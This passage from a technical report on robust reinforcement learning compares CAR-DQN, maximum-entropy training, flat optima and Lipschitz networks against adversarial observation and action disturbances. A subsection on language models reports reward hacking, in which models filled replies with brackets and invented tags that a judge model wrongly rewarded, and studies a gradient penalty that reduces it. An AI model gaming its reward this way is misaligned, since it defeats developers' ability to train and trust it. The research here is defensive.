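DQN is trained to approximate Q*, which by this theorem gives a robust policy. Yet in the 2024 experiments, an ordinary DQN scored 41,492 in the video game RoadRunner without disturbance and 0 when an attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of its brightness range. If the policy given by Q* is robust, the failure must come from how closely the network approximates Q*.

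Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the kind of error that training reduces. DQN's loss averages the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation across the states the agent has visited. This average can be small even when the gap is large in a few states. An undisturbed policy seldom encounters those states, but an attacker can look for them.

Suppose a task has states from 0 to 1, an attacker can shift the state reading by up to ε = 0.01, and the network's values are correct except in spikes one millionth wide, spaced 0.01 apart. Inside a spike, the value of the right action is too low by 10, which is enough to make a wrong action look better. The roughly one hundred spikes cover one ten-thousandth of the states, so the average error is only 0.001, and without an attack the policy errs only in those states. But every state lies within 0.01 of a spike, so the attacker can make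 the policy choose wrongly everywhere.

Suppose instead that the largest error is small. One action is best below 0.5 and the other above it, and the difference in their values is 10 times the distance from this switch. If no value is off by more than 0.005, the network can confuse the two actions only where their values differ by at most 0.01, which means within 0.001 of the switch. An attacker who can shift the reading by 0.01 can move it into that strip only from states within 0.011 of the switch, so 2.2% of the states are at risk. As the largest error shrinks towards zero, the share falls to 2ε, or 2%. Further training cannot remove this 2%, because a shift of 0.01 in those states moves the reading across the switch.

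The proofs in the two papers have the same structure. The states run from −1 to 1, one action moves left and the other right, and the reward grows with distance from the centre. Li and colleagues construct a Q-function with arbitrarily small average error that an attacker can exploit at every state. They then show that if the largest error is small enough, an attacker can exploit only roughly 2ε of the state space. The 2025 paper proves similar results for policies that output action probabilities, such as those of PPO, using a measure of the difference between distributions instead of the error in Q.

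The first half of this result shows that such spikes can occur, but it doesn't establish how often training produces them. A network whose output changes slowly cannot have spikes that are both tall and narrow. The collapse in RoadRunner fits the explanation, because the ordinary network plays well but has harmful inputs close to the frames it encounters. The collapse also fits other explanations. For example, slightly altered frames may be unlike anything in the training data, so training never corrected the network's values there.

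Reducing the largest error is also difficult. Nobody knows Q* in a realistic task, so training can only reduce the error in the Bellman equation. If that error is at most η for every state and action, the values are within η/(1−γ) of Q*. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing values within 1 of Q* requires a Bellman error of at most 0.01 for every state and action. Checking them all is impossible when the states are images, and it is much easier to estimate the average error from sampled experience than the maximum.

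### States near a switch in the best action

By definition, the intrinsic model excludes every attack that changes the right action. It still covers many attacks, including any that fool a network in a situation where the right action is clear. But when the true state and the reading require different actions, a policy that uses only the current reading cannot act correctly both when that reading is accurate and when an attack has produced it.

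The weaving aircraft described earlier is such a case, because each false bearing puts the intruder on the wrong side of the aircraft's nose. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the aircraft's policy is robust, however well a network approximates Q*.

Li and colleagues reply that such states are rare. They prove that if B*(s) differs from B(s), then s lies within ε of either a state where two actions tie for best or a jump in Q* that changes the best action. They consider ties nearly absent from complex tasks and jumps exceptional, and they estimate the volume of the excluded states at around εᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions. With seven state variables, as in ACAS Xu, each scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 would give a volume of about 10⁻¹⁴ of the state space.

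Their proof supports that rate only when Q* is continuous and the ties are a finite number of isolated points. Ties are not usually isolated. If turning left is better in one region and turning right in another, and Q* is continuous, then any path between the regions must pass through a tie. The ties therefore form a wall between the regions. This wall is a point on a line, a curve in a square, and a six-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space. The states within ε of a wall form a layer of thickness 2ε, so their volume shrinks in proportion to ε in any number of dimensions. A flat wall across the seven-dimensional cube puts 2% of the states at risk, rather than a fraction of 10⁻¹⁴.

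Requiring ties to be isolated is very restrictive, because isolated points cannot separate one part of a solid region from another in two or more dimensions. If Q* is continuous there and the ties are isolated, the same action must be best at every other state, and the policy hardly needs to observe anything. The εᵈ rate therefore holds for tasks in which robustness is trivial. Allowing jumps in Q* does not fix the estimate. The papers argue that the jumps occupy zero volume, but a surface also has zero volume, and the volume of the layer around it shrinks only in proportion to ε.

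Even 2% of the volume may be too much, because volume does not measure how often a system visits a state or what happens there. Collision avoidance systems exist partly to handle nearly head-on encounters, which lie close to the wall between left and right turns. An attacker or a persistent sensor error can also keep the system near a wall, as the weaving example shows.

How much a wrong choice costs depends on how steeply the values change. Suppose the Q* value of each action changes by at most K per unit of distance. Within ε of a reading that calls for a different action, the two actions can differ in value by at most 2Kε. The ordinary optimal policy then loses at most 2Kε per step to any attacker who stays inside B(s), and at most

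2Kε / (1−γ)

in total. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and K = 1, the total is at most 2, which is negligible if returns run from −100 to 100. With K = 50 it could reach 100. This is a real argument for the robustness of optimal policies in gentle tasks, and it does not require the attacker to stay inside B*(s). Small losses per step can still add up, however, as they do in the weaving encounter.

Some switches are also abrupt. A car approaching a junction, for example, reaches a last point at which it can still stop. Braking is safe up to that point, but just past it, braking would leave the car in the middle of the crossing traffic, and continuing is better. Because the value of braking drops suddenly there, no modest K exists, and a small error in the measured distance can lead the policy to choose a fatal action.

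At such places a good controller may have to give up some nominal return, for instance by braking earlier than an exact distance reading would require. It could also use memory, which partially observed problems typically require, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The theorem's ideal policy does neither because neither is needed in the theorem's model.

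The evidence from video games favours Li and colleagues. They show frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the best action is clearly the same for the altered image as for the original. Changing each pixel by 1/255 of its range cannot move the ball or a car to another place on the screen, so the altered frame still shows the same situation, with slight errors. This evidence does not extend to sensors that measure a bearing, because a bearing that is off by three degrees is also an ordinary reading of a different situation.

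### CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO

Li and colleagues turned their analysis into a training framework called consistent adversarial robust reinforcement learning. Its DQN version, CAR-DQN, tries to reduce the largest Bellman error instead of the average. It cannot search the whole state space, so it searches near the states in each batch of experience. For the i-th example in a batch, with state sᵢ, action aᵢ, reward rᵢ and next state sᵢ′, it computes

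eᵢ = max over x in B(sᵢ) of | rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Q̄(sᵢ′,a′) − Q(x,aᵢ) |

where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The target comes from the true state, because the program has no record of what would have followed from x. The loss is a weighted sum of these errors:

L = Σᵢ αᵢ eᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(eᵢ/λ)

A small λ gives nearly all the weight to the worst example in the batch, and a very large λ produces a plain average. To handle the worst x, the program uses either interval bound propagation or projected gradient descent. Projected gradient descent adjusts the reading in small harmful steps and may not find the worst one. CAR-PPO applies the same idea to PPO. It finds the reading that most damages PPO's objective at each sampled state, gives more weight to the worst samples, and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

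CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO both need a stated disturbance set because their training loss depends on ε, although the maximum error in the theory does not. They count as adversarial training under this report's definition, even though the argument behind them is about the robustness of the ordinary optimal policy.

For the DQN experiments, Li and colleagues started from a standard network trained for 6 million steps on each of four Atari games. They trained it for another 4.5 million steps with each robust method, raising ε from 0 to 1/255 along the way. They then averaged scores over 50 episodes while an attacker tried, frame by frame, to make the network's preferred action less likely. RoadRunner, the hardest game, separated the methods most clearly. These are the scores under projected gradient descent, for the versions trained with calculated bounds:

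| Method | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN (SA-Reg penalty) | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

At the disturbance size used in training, CAR-DQN's score does not drop under this attack and is the highest of the methods. At three and five times that size, it falls well behind RADIAL-DQN, so the method closest to the theory's ideal within the stated set of disturbances is not the most robust to larger ones. The order varies by game. In BankHeist at 5/255, CAR-DQN scored 1,191 and RADIAL-DQN 1,093, and in Pong both kept the maximum score of 21 against this attack.

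CAR-DQN also had the lowest certified share in RoadRunner. Calculated bounds guaranteed that its action would not change in 76% of frames, compared with 99% for RADIAL-DQN. When Li and colleagues trained CAR-DQN with gradient descent instead, it still scored 43,286 under attack at 1/255, but the bounds certified none of its frames. A policy can thus resist the attacks used in a test even when no one can prove that it would resist other attacks.

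High scores with and without attack are consistent with the claim that robustness need not reduce performance. CAR-DQN's higher score without attack in RoadRunner is weaker evidence, since part of the increase may come from the additional training. The Atari tests also used a weaker kind of attacker, which plans one frame at a time.

Other experiments help to identify the source of the robustness. Li and colleagues trained agents to reduce the average or the average squared Bellman error, and compared them with CAR-DQN at ε = 1/255. In RoadRunner, attacks reduced the average-error agent's score from 43,795 to 0 and the squared-error agent's from 30,620 to 0, while CAR-DQN's fell only from 49,500 to 48,230. They take this as confirmation that robustness depends on the largest error. The Freeway result fits this explanation less well, because the squared-error agent scored 21.8 without attack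 and 21.7 under attack. Its low score without attack would be consistent with a policy that barely responds to the image.

A further comparison suggests that most of the benefit comes from searching B(s), the stated set around each state. With λ set to infinity, CAR-DQN gives every example in the batch equal weight but still searches for the worst reading near each one. It scored 36,760 under attack in RoadRunner, while the agent that reduced the average error scored 0. Emphasising the worst examples helps in moderation, but putting all the weight on the single worst one, with λ = 0, lowered the score to 24,540, apparently because training made no use of the rest of the batch.

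For CAR-PPO, Li and colleagues used four simulated robots that hop, walk or run. They trained 17 agents with each method, reported the agent with middling performance, and attacked it in six ways, including two attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the lowest return under any of the six attacks, with CAR-PPO in its gradient-descent version:

| Robot | ε | PPO, no attack | PPO, worst attack | Best earlier method, worst attack | CAR-PPO, no attack | CAR-PPO, worst attack |
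|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 79 | 1,286 | 3,711 | 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,622 | 336 | 1,064 | 4,755 | 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | −213 | 2,270 | 5,053 | 4,860 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | −3,107 | 2,364 | 5,029 | 3,099 |

On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO kept at least 90% of its return under the worst attack, and its nominal return was no lower than ordinary PPO's. Under attack, it lost more than half of its return on Hopper and over a third on Ant, where its nominal return was also about 7% below PPO's. The experiments cannot show whether these losses come from imperfect training or from states where the disturbance changes the right action.

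The results also depend heavily on tuning. On Walker2d, λ = 100 gave a worst-case return of 4,303, but λ = 10 gave 1,098 and λ = 1,000 gave 1,362, which is close to the best earlier method's return. A developer whose choice of λ was off by a factor of ten would have lost most of the advantage.

The theorem does not cover these robots in any case, because its proofs assume a finite list of actions, such as five advisories. A robot's actions are continuous torques, and the best torque usually changes slightly whenever the state does. Nearby states therefore almost never share exactly the same best action, so the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state is very small. A robot can tolerate a slightly wrong torque much better than an aircraft can tolerate a turn in the wrong direction, and CAR-PPO probably succeeds more because of that tolerance than because nearby states share a best action.

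The theorem removes one objection to intrinsic robustness, that developers must in principle choose between performance and robustness. When nearby readings share the right action, training for return alone aims at a policy that is also robust. But developers still lack a way to get close enough to that policy without specifying a disturbance set. The ordinary DQN and PPO agents in these experiments were trained without one, and the strongest attacks cut most agents' returns to almost nothing.

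## Robustness from randomness, flat optima and smooth networks

Developers can steer training towards robust policies without describing an attacker. They can reward the policy for choosing actions at random, search for network parameters around which the return hardly changes, or limit how fast the network's output changes with its input. Researchers have proved results for each approach, but for different disturbances. Only the third approach gives a direct guarantee against false observations, which are the main danger for the aircraft.

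### Rewarding randomness

SAC is a form of maximum-entropy training, which adds a bonus for randomness to the return. Leaving out discounting, the objective is

J_ent(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

H is the entropy of the policy's choice, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). It is 0 when the policy always picks the same action and ln 2, about 0.69, when it picks between two actions with equal probability. The temperature α sets how much reward the policy should give up for randomness. If there is only one state, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α).

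Suppose two actions pay 1.0 and 0.9, and α = 1. The best policy picks the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or about 52.5%. Here is how it compares with a policy that always picks the better action:

| Rewards in operation | Random policy earns | Fixed choice earns |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (1.0 and 0.9) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| First reward falls by 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Second reward falls by 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

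The random policy does about 0.05 worse than the fixed one when nothing changes. It does better if a change harms the favoured action, but worse if the change harms the other action.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this insurance is the best available in a particular sense. For a single state and α = 1, an identity in their appendix implies that for any new rewards r̃,

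E[r̃] ≥ E[r] + H(π) − log Σₐ exp( r(a) − r̃(a) )

The first two terms on the right are the maximum-entropy objective. The last term measures the change in rewards and doesn't depend on the policy. So whatever the limit on an attacker's changes, the policy with the highest maximum-entropy objective also has the highest guaranteed reward.

In the example, the objective is 0.952 + 0.692 = 1.644. Lowering the first reward by 0.5 counts as a change of size log(e^0.5 + 1) = 0.974. Subtracting this from the objective gives a guarantee of 0.670, just under the 0.69 the policy actually earns. The most harmful change of the same size would lower both rewards to 0.67. The fixed choice has no entropy, and its guarantee is 1 − 0.974 = 0.026, because an attacker can concentrate on the one action it uses.

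Eysenbach and Levine do not subtract the cost in their theorem, which equates the objective with the worst-case return over a set of rewards. In this example, the worst-case return would then be 1.644. No policy can earn that much with the original rewards, so the set would have to exclude them. Subtracting the cost fixes this without changing which policy is best in the example.

Changes in how the environment responds are harder. For these, the theorem requires training on a pessimistic reward:

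r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a)

T is the number of steps, and the original reward r must be positive. The second term gives a higher reward in states where the outcome is already uncertain, which makes the policy harder for an attacker to exploit. If the environment is equally noisy everywhere, this term is a constant and the developer can ignore it. Otherwise, computing it requires a good model of the environment, which developers often lack. A developer who runs SAC on the ordinary reward gets a guarantee for a different reward function from the one they care about.

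How large a change the guarantee allows is also unclear. Eysenbach and Levine show that the attacker's budget is at least the policy's total entropy, so a higher temperature should enlarge the set of changes the guarantee covers. But in their worked example, an attacker needs a budget of ½β² + 5.65 to make the environment noisier and shift the next state by β. The actions there lie between −10 and 10, so the entropy per step can't exceed ln 20, or about 3.0. The entropy bound alone therefore doesn't guarantee tolerance of any shift in that example.

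The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. A policy trained with TD3, a standard method without an entropy bonus, always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy, trained with SAC, had learned many routes and often got around it. In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most harmful change in the hole's position. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the change was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did.

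They also compared maximum-entropy training with two methods that train against an opponent, on robots whose masses changed after training. Maximum-entropy training with a large temperature was at least competitive with the other two. In another experiment, they moved the puck in the middle of an attempt. All the policies did well when the puck wasn't moved, but only the one trained with the largest temperature tolerated big moves.

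Adding noise to a fixed policy isn't equivalent to maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, noise helped the ordinary policy get around a new obstacle, but also sent it into areas with a large penalty. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic beside those areas and more random once it had passed them.

In safety-critical use, a policy that "often" gets around an obstacle may not be enough, and the randomness itself can be dangerous. Suppose a fatal action is worth 10 less than the right one at temperature 1. The policy picks it with probability 0.0045%, so with one such decision per second, the chance of a fatal choice within an hour is about 15%. A developer can lower the temperature, enlarge the penalty, or always take the most likely action in operation, but each of these reduces the randomness that the theorem relies on.

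### Randomness and false observations

The theorem does not cover disturbed observations, because it assumes the policy receives the true state. A false reading makes the policy use the action probabilities meant for another state. Suppose left is worth 5 more than right in one state, and right is worth 5 more than left in another. At temperature 1, the policy picks the better action 99.3% of the time. If an attacker swaps the readings, this falls to 0.7%, hardly better than a fixed policy that is always wrong. Randomness would do little to protect the weaving aircraft if its policy clearly preferred one action at each false bearing.

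Maximum-entropy training can still help with observation noise indirectly. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations (a simplified model of convection) and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (which describes unstable patterns such as flame fronts). They trained ten PPO policies with accurate observations at each of five entropy levels, including zero. Then they added Gaussian noise to the observations and measured how much the cost of control rose.

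On the Lorenz system, robustness increased with entropy up to the highest level tested. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, it increased only up to a point, then declined. A developer would have had to test different levels to find the right one.

The entropy bonus in these experiments shrank to zero in the first quarter of training, and the policies then trained for return alone. The benefit therefore came from the parameters that training reached. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that the more robust policies tended to have smaller network weights, which limit how sharply the output can respond to the input. They also found signs of flatter optima. These are correlations in two systems under random noise, and they don't show how the policies would fare against the most harmful reading.

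### Flat optima

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to raise the return. The best parameters it finds may sit on a sharp peak, where a small change in θ greatly lowers the return, or on a broad plateau, where such a change barely affects it. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) argue that a policy on a plateau also tolerates disturbances to its actions.

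Their argument concerns policies that draw actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread around a mean μ_θ(s). It goes as follows:

1. A small parameter change e moves the mean action by about J(s)e, where J(s) is the matrix of derivatives of the mean with respect to the parameters.
2. Moving the mean of a normal distribution has the same effect as adding that amount to every action it produces.
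3. If the return stays the same for every e up to some size E, it also stays the same under the action disturbances that those parameter changes would produce.

From this they conclude that the policy tolerates action disturbances up to a size Δ, where

Δ ≤ ‖J‖E + O(E²)

The inequality gives an upper bound on the disturbance the policy tolerates, whereas an approval body would want a lower bound as a safety guarantee. The argument also covers only disturbance patterns that a single change to the parameters can produce. For example, in a policy a = θs, with s between −1 and 1, raising θ by 0.1 shifts the action by 0.1 at s = 1, by −0.1 at s = −1, and not at all at s = 0. No change in θ matches a steady wind that shifts every action by 0.1, so the return could be flat in θ and still collapse in the wind. A network with thousands of parameters can produce many more patterns, but an attacker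 who chooses a separate disturbance in each state may still find a pattern that the network cannot produce.

To find plateaus, Lee and Yoon combine PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique from image classification. At each update, SAM moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. The move is a kind of attack on the network's own parameters, so the developer need not specify any disturbance to sensors or actuators.

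In a simple navigation task, PPO took the shortest path through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while SAM+PPO kept a safer distance. Lee and Yoon then tested three simulated robots with random noise on their actions (standard deviation 0.2) or a torso 20% heavier than in training. They included RARL, an adversarial training method in which an opponent disturbs the robot during training. The table gives the return before and after each disturbance:

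| Robot and disturbance | PPO | RARL | SAM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, action noise | 4,758 → 1,469 | 4,996 → 3,412 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| Hopper, action noise | 3,217 → 1,467 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| Walker2d, action noise | 4,883 → 607 | 4,020 → 764 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| HalfCheetah, heavier torso | 4,837 → 3,865 | 6,561 → 6,016 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
| Hopper, heavier torso | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
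| Walker2d, heavier torso | 4,957 → 782 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → 5,284 |

SAM+PPO did best in every row, with and without the disturbance, although it trained without an adversary. This is some of the most direct evidence that a developer can make a policy robust without adversarial training and without giving up nominal return. SAM+PPO still lost 60% of its return on Walker2d under action noise. The noise was also random, whereas the theory is about the worst case, and none of these tests disturbed the observations.

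Flatness is hard to use as a measure of safety because curvature values are not readily comparable between tasks. Lee and Yoon report the largest curvature of the return around each policy. SAM cut it from about 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah, but ordinary PPO on Hopper had a value of only 131 and still lost more than half its return to action noise.

SAM also needs tuning and extra computation. On Hopper, ρ = 0.01 worked best, smaller values gave little benefit, and values of 0.05 and above made training unstable. Each training iteration took 20% to 77% longer, based on the times Lee and Yoon list.

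Others have applied SAM to different parts of reinforcement learning. In *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning by Converging to Flatter Minima*, Ramasubramanian, Freed and colleagues (2025) use it to train a model of the environment, and get better policies without changing how the policy is trained.

### Flat optima in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models after their initial training. The policy is the language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole reply. The reward usually comes from a proxy for what the developer wants, such as a second model that scores the replies. The language model can learn to exploit the proxy's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

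Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, build on Lee and Yoon's argument to address this. If similar replies deserve similar rewards, then a proxy that gives them very different rewards must be wrong about at least one of them. They prove, for normally distributed actions and a smooth proxy, that a flat optimum makes such pairs of replies less likely. Training therefore maximises

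J(θ) − γ ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the parameters, and γ here is the weight of the penalty, not the discount factor. The usual alternative, a KL penalty, keeps the model close to where it started. The table compares them on models from the Qwen 2.5 family:

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
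| AlpacaFarm instructions, 3 billion parameters (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K arithmetic with a model as judge, 1.5 billion (accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K arithmetic with a rule-based reward, 1.5 billion (accuracy) | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The most dramatic result is in the second row, where the model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before this training to 1.9% after training without a penalty. In a smaller model trained the same way, Ackermann and colleagues observed replies full of brackets and invented tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. The size of the gradient rose as this reward hacking began. On MATH, a set of harder problems with a rule-based reward, accuracy was 57.6% with the gradient penalty and 54.8% with no penalty.

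These results support the idea that flat optima protect against errors in the reward during training, but they are not evidence about false sensor readings in operation. The theory assumes continuous actions, while language models output tokens from a fixed list. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that an optimum can be flat and wrong. For example, if a judge consistently prefers long replies, a whole region of long, bad replies might get a high reward.

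The penalty adds little to the total training time here, because generating replies takes most of it. In the MATH runs, the penalty raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses SAM itself for the same kind of training, to counter the model's tendency to concentrate on fewer kinds of answer.

### Smooth networks and the margin calculation

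A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how fast its output can change. If g_i(s) is the score the network gives to action i, then for any two inputs s and x,

|g_i(s) − g_i(x)| ≤ L ‖s − x‖∞

If L is known, we can calculate when a false reading cannot change the chosen action. Let a be the action with the highest score, b any other action, and m the margin between the two highest scores.

1. A reading within ε of the truth lowers the score of a by at most Lε.
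2. The same reading raises the score of b by at most Lε.
3. The gap between them was at least m, so it is still at least m − 2Lε.

The choice therefore can't change as long as

ε < m / (2L)

Suppose an aircraft policy measures bearings in units of 180 degrees, its network has L = 10, and it scores a right turn at 0.9 and the next best advisory at 0.3. The margin is 0.6, so the advisory will not change if the error in every input is below 0.6/(2L) = 0.03 on that input's scale, which is 5.4 degrees for bearing. If the margin were only 0.1, the bearing limit would be 0.9 degrees. Multiplying every score by ten would not raise the limit, because it would multiply both the margin and L by ten.

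This guarantee holds against every reading within the limit, and the program can check it while running, using the scores it has already computed. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, that the certificate requires a single pass through the network. A small L also rules out the tall, narrow spikes described in the previous section.

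L is hard to determine. For an ordinary network, multiplying the norms of its layers gives an upper bound. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that deleting weights never raises this bound, but also warns that it can be loose. If the bound is a hundred times L, the guaranteed ε is a hundred times smaller than L itself would give.

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* by using a network with L = 1 by construction. Each unit adds an offset to every input, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and sums them with weights (1−ρ), (1−ρ)ρ, (1−ρ)ρ² and so on, where ρ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If no input changes by more than δ, neither do the absolute values, and sorting can't make the largest change any bigger. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the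 output also changes by at most δ, however many layers the network has.

Such networks are awkward to train by trial and error, so their method, SortRL, uses distillation. The smooth network learns to copy the actions of a teacher, an ordinary DQN or PPO policy, on a fixed set of recorded states. A second term in the loss widens the margin, up to a chosen threshold, wherever the network agrees with the teacher. Training involves no attacker and no search for harmful readings, although whoever chooses the threshold presumably has some ε in mind.

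In the video game RoadRunner, SortRL scored 43,697 without an attack and 40,905 when the attacker could change each pixel by 5/255 of its range. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 31,545 under that attack, and the ordinary DQN scored 0. Across four Atari games, attacks of this strength reduced SortRL's score by an average of less than 1.7% from its own score without an attack, while RADIAL's fell by about 18%. At 1/255, the margin calculation certified more than 99.6% of SortRL's actions in each game. In Freeway, SortRL still led at 20/255, scoring 27.2 against 21.2 for the best alternative.

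Without perturbations, SortRL roughly matched its DQN teachers on the Atari games and scored slightly below PPO on two simple control tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander. Nie and colleagues suggest that widening the margins may make the network less able to represent a good policy.

### Where smoothness stops helping

Nie and colleagues' formal objective requires a margin of at least 2ε between the two best action scores in every state. If the states vary continuously, no useful policy can achieve this, because the two scores are equal wherever the preferred action switches. This matters little in video games, where a slightly altered frame still shows the same situation. But when the policy observes bearings, the certificate fails close to the aircraft's nose, which is where the weaving attack works.

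Smoothness can do harm when actions are continuous. Suppose the policy outputs a turn rate between 3 degrees per second left and 3 degrees per second right, and the rate varies smoothly with the intruder's bearing. The rate has to pass through zero between those extremes, so at some bearing, probably close to straight ahead, the aircraft doesn't turn at all. If the turn rate could change by at most 1 degree per second for each degree of bearing, the switch from full left to full right would take at least 6 degrees of bearing, and the turn would be weak across most of that range. A good policy here has to switch abruptly between turning left and turning right. It could also use memory to keep turning the way it started, and ACAS Xu's inputs include the previous advisory.

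Later work has run into similar problems. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that no single constant suits every region of the input space, so one global limit can keep training from reaching the best policy. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports that limits built into the network also slow its computations, which matters for a robot that must react in real time. That paper instead adds a smoothing penalty during training, which gave a four-legged robot a smoother, more energy-efficient walk that coped with sudden changes in the commanded speed. However, a penalty does not fix L, so it provides no certificate.

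Much of this newer research aims more at smooth movement than at safety under attack. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on humanoid robots used Lipschitz limits mainly to reduce oscillation. *POISE* (2026) also aims for smooth control, by regularising the critic (the network that estimates values during training).

Recent theory is closer to what safety-critical use requires. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) contains a theorem that links a policy's Lipschitz constant to how much return it can lose when its observations are wrong by a bounded amount. The theorem covers policies that copy recorded behaviour, and it assumes that the environment's rewards and transitions are also smooth. That assumption fails for the car approaching a junction, because there is an abrupt last point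 at which it can brake in time.

### What each method protects and costs

| Method | What the proof covers | Nominal return in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy training | Changed rewards, and changed dynamics if training uses the pessimistic reward | Good on the robot tasks, though randomness costs something wherever one action is clearly best |
| Flat optima (SAM+PPO) | Changed actions, for patterns that a small parameter change could produce | Higher than PPO on all three robots |
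| Lipschitz networks (SortRL) | Any false observation within m/(2L) | About equal to the teacher on Atari, slightly lower on two control tasks |

None of these experiments shows the large loss of nominal return that was unavoidable in the three-state example. However, most of them use games and simulated robots, where a near miss carries no penalty, and the researchers chose settings that worked well.

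The methods might also complement each other. An aircraft policy could use a smooth network to resist small bearing errors and a flat optimum to tolerate a pilot who turns too slowly. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that entropy early in training was associated with smaller weights and flatter optima, which suggests that the properties are partly linked. But nobody in these studies trained one policy with all three methods and tested it against every kind of disturbance.

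To use these methods, an engineer must also choose a temperature, a radius ρ or a margin threshold. The temperature is in units of reward and ρ is in units of network parameters, so neither translates into degrees of bearing error. The engineer has to try several values and test each policy against the disturbances that matter. A Lipschitz constant relates the margin to bearing error. With L = 10, a policy needs a margin above 0.33 to withstand a 3-degree error, which the engineer can compare with the sensor's specifications.

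## Experiments on ordinary and adversarially trained policies

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a policy will withstand disturbances, but the policy may still prove robust in tests. Researchers have tested this mainly on simulated robots and video games, where ordinarily trained policies often fail under very small disturbances. Adversarial training improves results against disturbances like those used in training, but it can leave a policy no better, or even worse, against other kinds.

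### How a small disturbance grows

Suppose a policy receives one false reading and accurate readings from then on. The false reading changes one action, which leaves the system in a slightly different state. The policy may then correct the difference, or the difference may grow at every step until the system behaves quite differently.

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures this growth. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

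δ · e^(λt)

The copies come together if λ is negative and separate if it is positive. The exact definition of λ is the average growth rate of the distance between them over a very long time, for a starting distance close to zero.

The exponent λ depends on the policy and the environment together, so a smooth policy does not always give a stable system. A small Lipschitz constant limits how far one false reading can change an action, but it does not ensure that the system recovers afterwards. For example, suppose a system follows s′ = 2s + a, where s is the state, a is the action and the target is s = 0. The policy a = −0.5s has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 and gives s′ = 1.5s, so differences grow (λ = 0.41). The policy a = −1.8s is less smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1.8, but it gives s′ = 0.2s, so differences shrink (λ = −1.61). With a constant sensor error of 0.01, the state settles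 0.0225 from the target under the second policy but drifts away without limit under the first.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this exponent for policies from ordinary training. They trained three policies per task with each of SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on that model's predictions. The seven simulated tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a cheetah run. They followed gaps of 0.0001 from 20 starting states for 1,000 steps, rescaling the gaps every 10 steps to keep them small.

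With no policy acting, the largest exponent was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 made it negative in the point-mass and pole tasks, so their policies corrected small differences there. Dreamer V3 made it positive even in those tasks, and all three methods made it positive for the walker and the cheetah. Where it was positive, the system was chaotic, meaning that nearby paths separated quickly but stayed within a limited region. Changing the walker's starting torso angle by just 0.0005 degrees put a SAC policy on a clearly different path after about 50 steps.

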